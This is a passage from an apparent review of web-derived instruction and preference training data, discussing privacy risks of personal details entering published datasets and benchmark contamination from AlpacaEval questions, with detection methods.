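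The risk to privacy depends on how much of a text reaches the training data. The journalism article names two people who worked at the institute that held the workshop, but their names don't appear in the generated prompt or in either response. A prompt with copied excerpts, which Zhu and colleagues allow, could contain a name or a medical detail. If the developer publishes the dataset, that detail can spread even after the writer has deleted the original post. The documents that Padhi and colleagues chose avoid most of this problem because organisations published them as statements of policy. But they contain no personal experience, which is one of the main reasons to use people's posts.

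### Test questions in the training data

Web pages used as source texts can contain material from public benchmarks. If a page reprints a test question and discusses the answer, instruction inference may recover the question almost word for word. Developers would then be training the policy model on questions used to test it.

Even a small leak could matter. If 40 of AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions were in the training data, and this raised the model's win rate on them from 27% to 60%, its overall win rate would rise by 1.6 points. In four of the five comparisons between web-derived and UltraFeedback data, the difference was only 2 to 3 points.

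Tan and colleagues don't report searching for copied or paraphrased test questions. Their prompts are close to AlpacaEval's, but similar subjects and phrasing could explain this without any leak. Zhu and colleagues checked their human instructions for overlap with the benchmarks, but don't report checking the million generated ones, which could contain test questions from the web documents.

Developers can look for copied questions by searching the prompts for long runs of words that also occur in a benchmark. Paraphrases are harder to find, but they can use embeddings to identify the most similar prompts for a person to inspect. They can then remove the matches, retrain and see whether the advantage remains.
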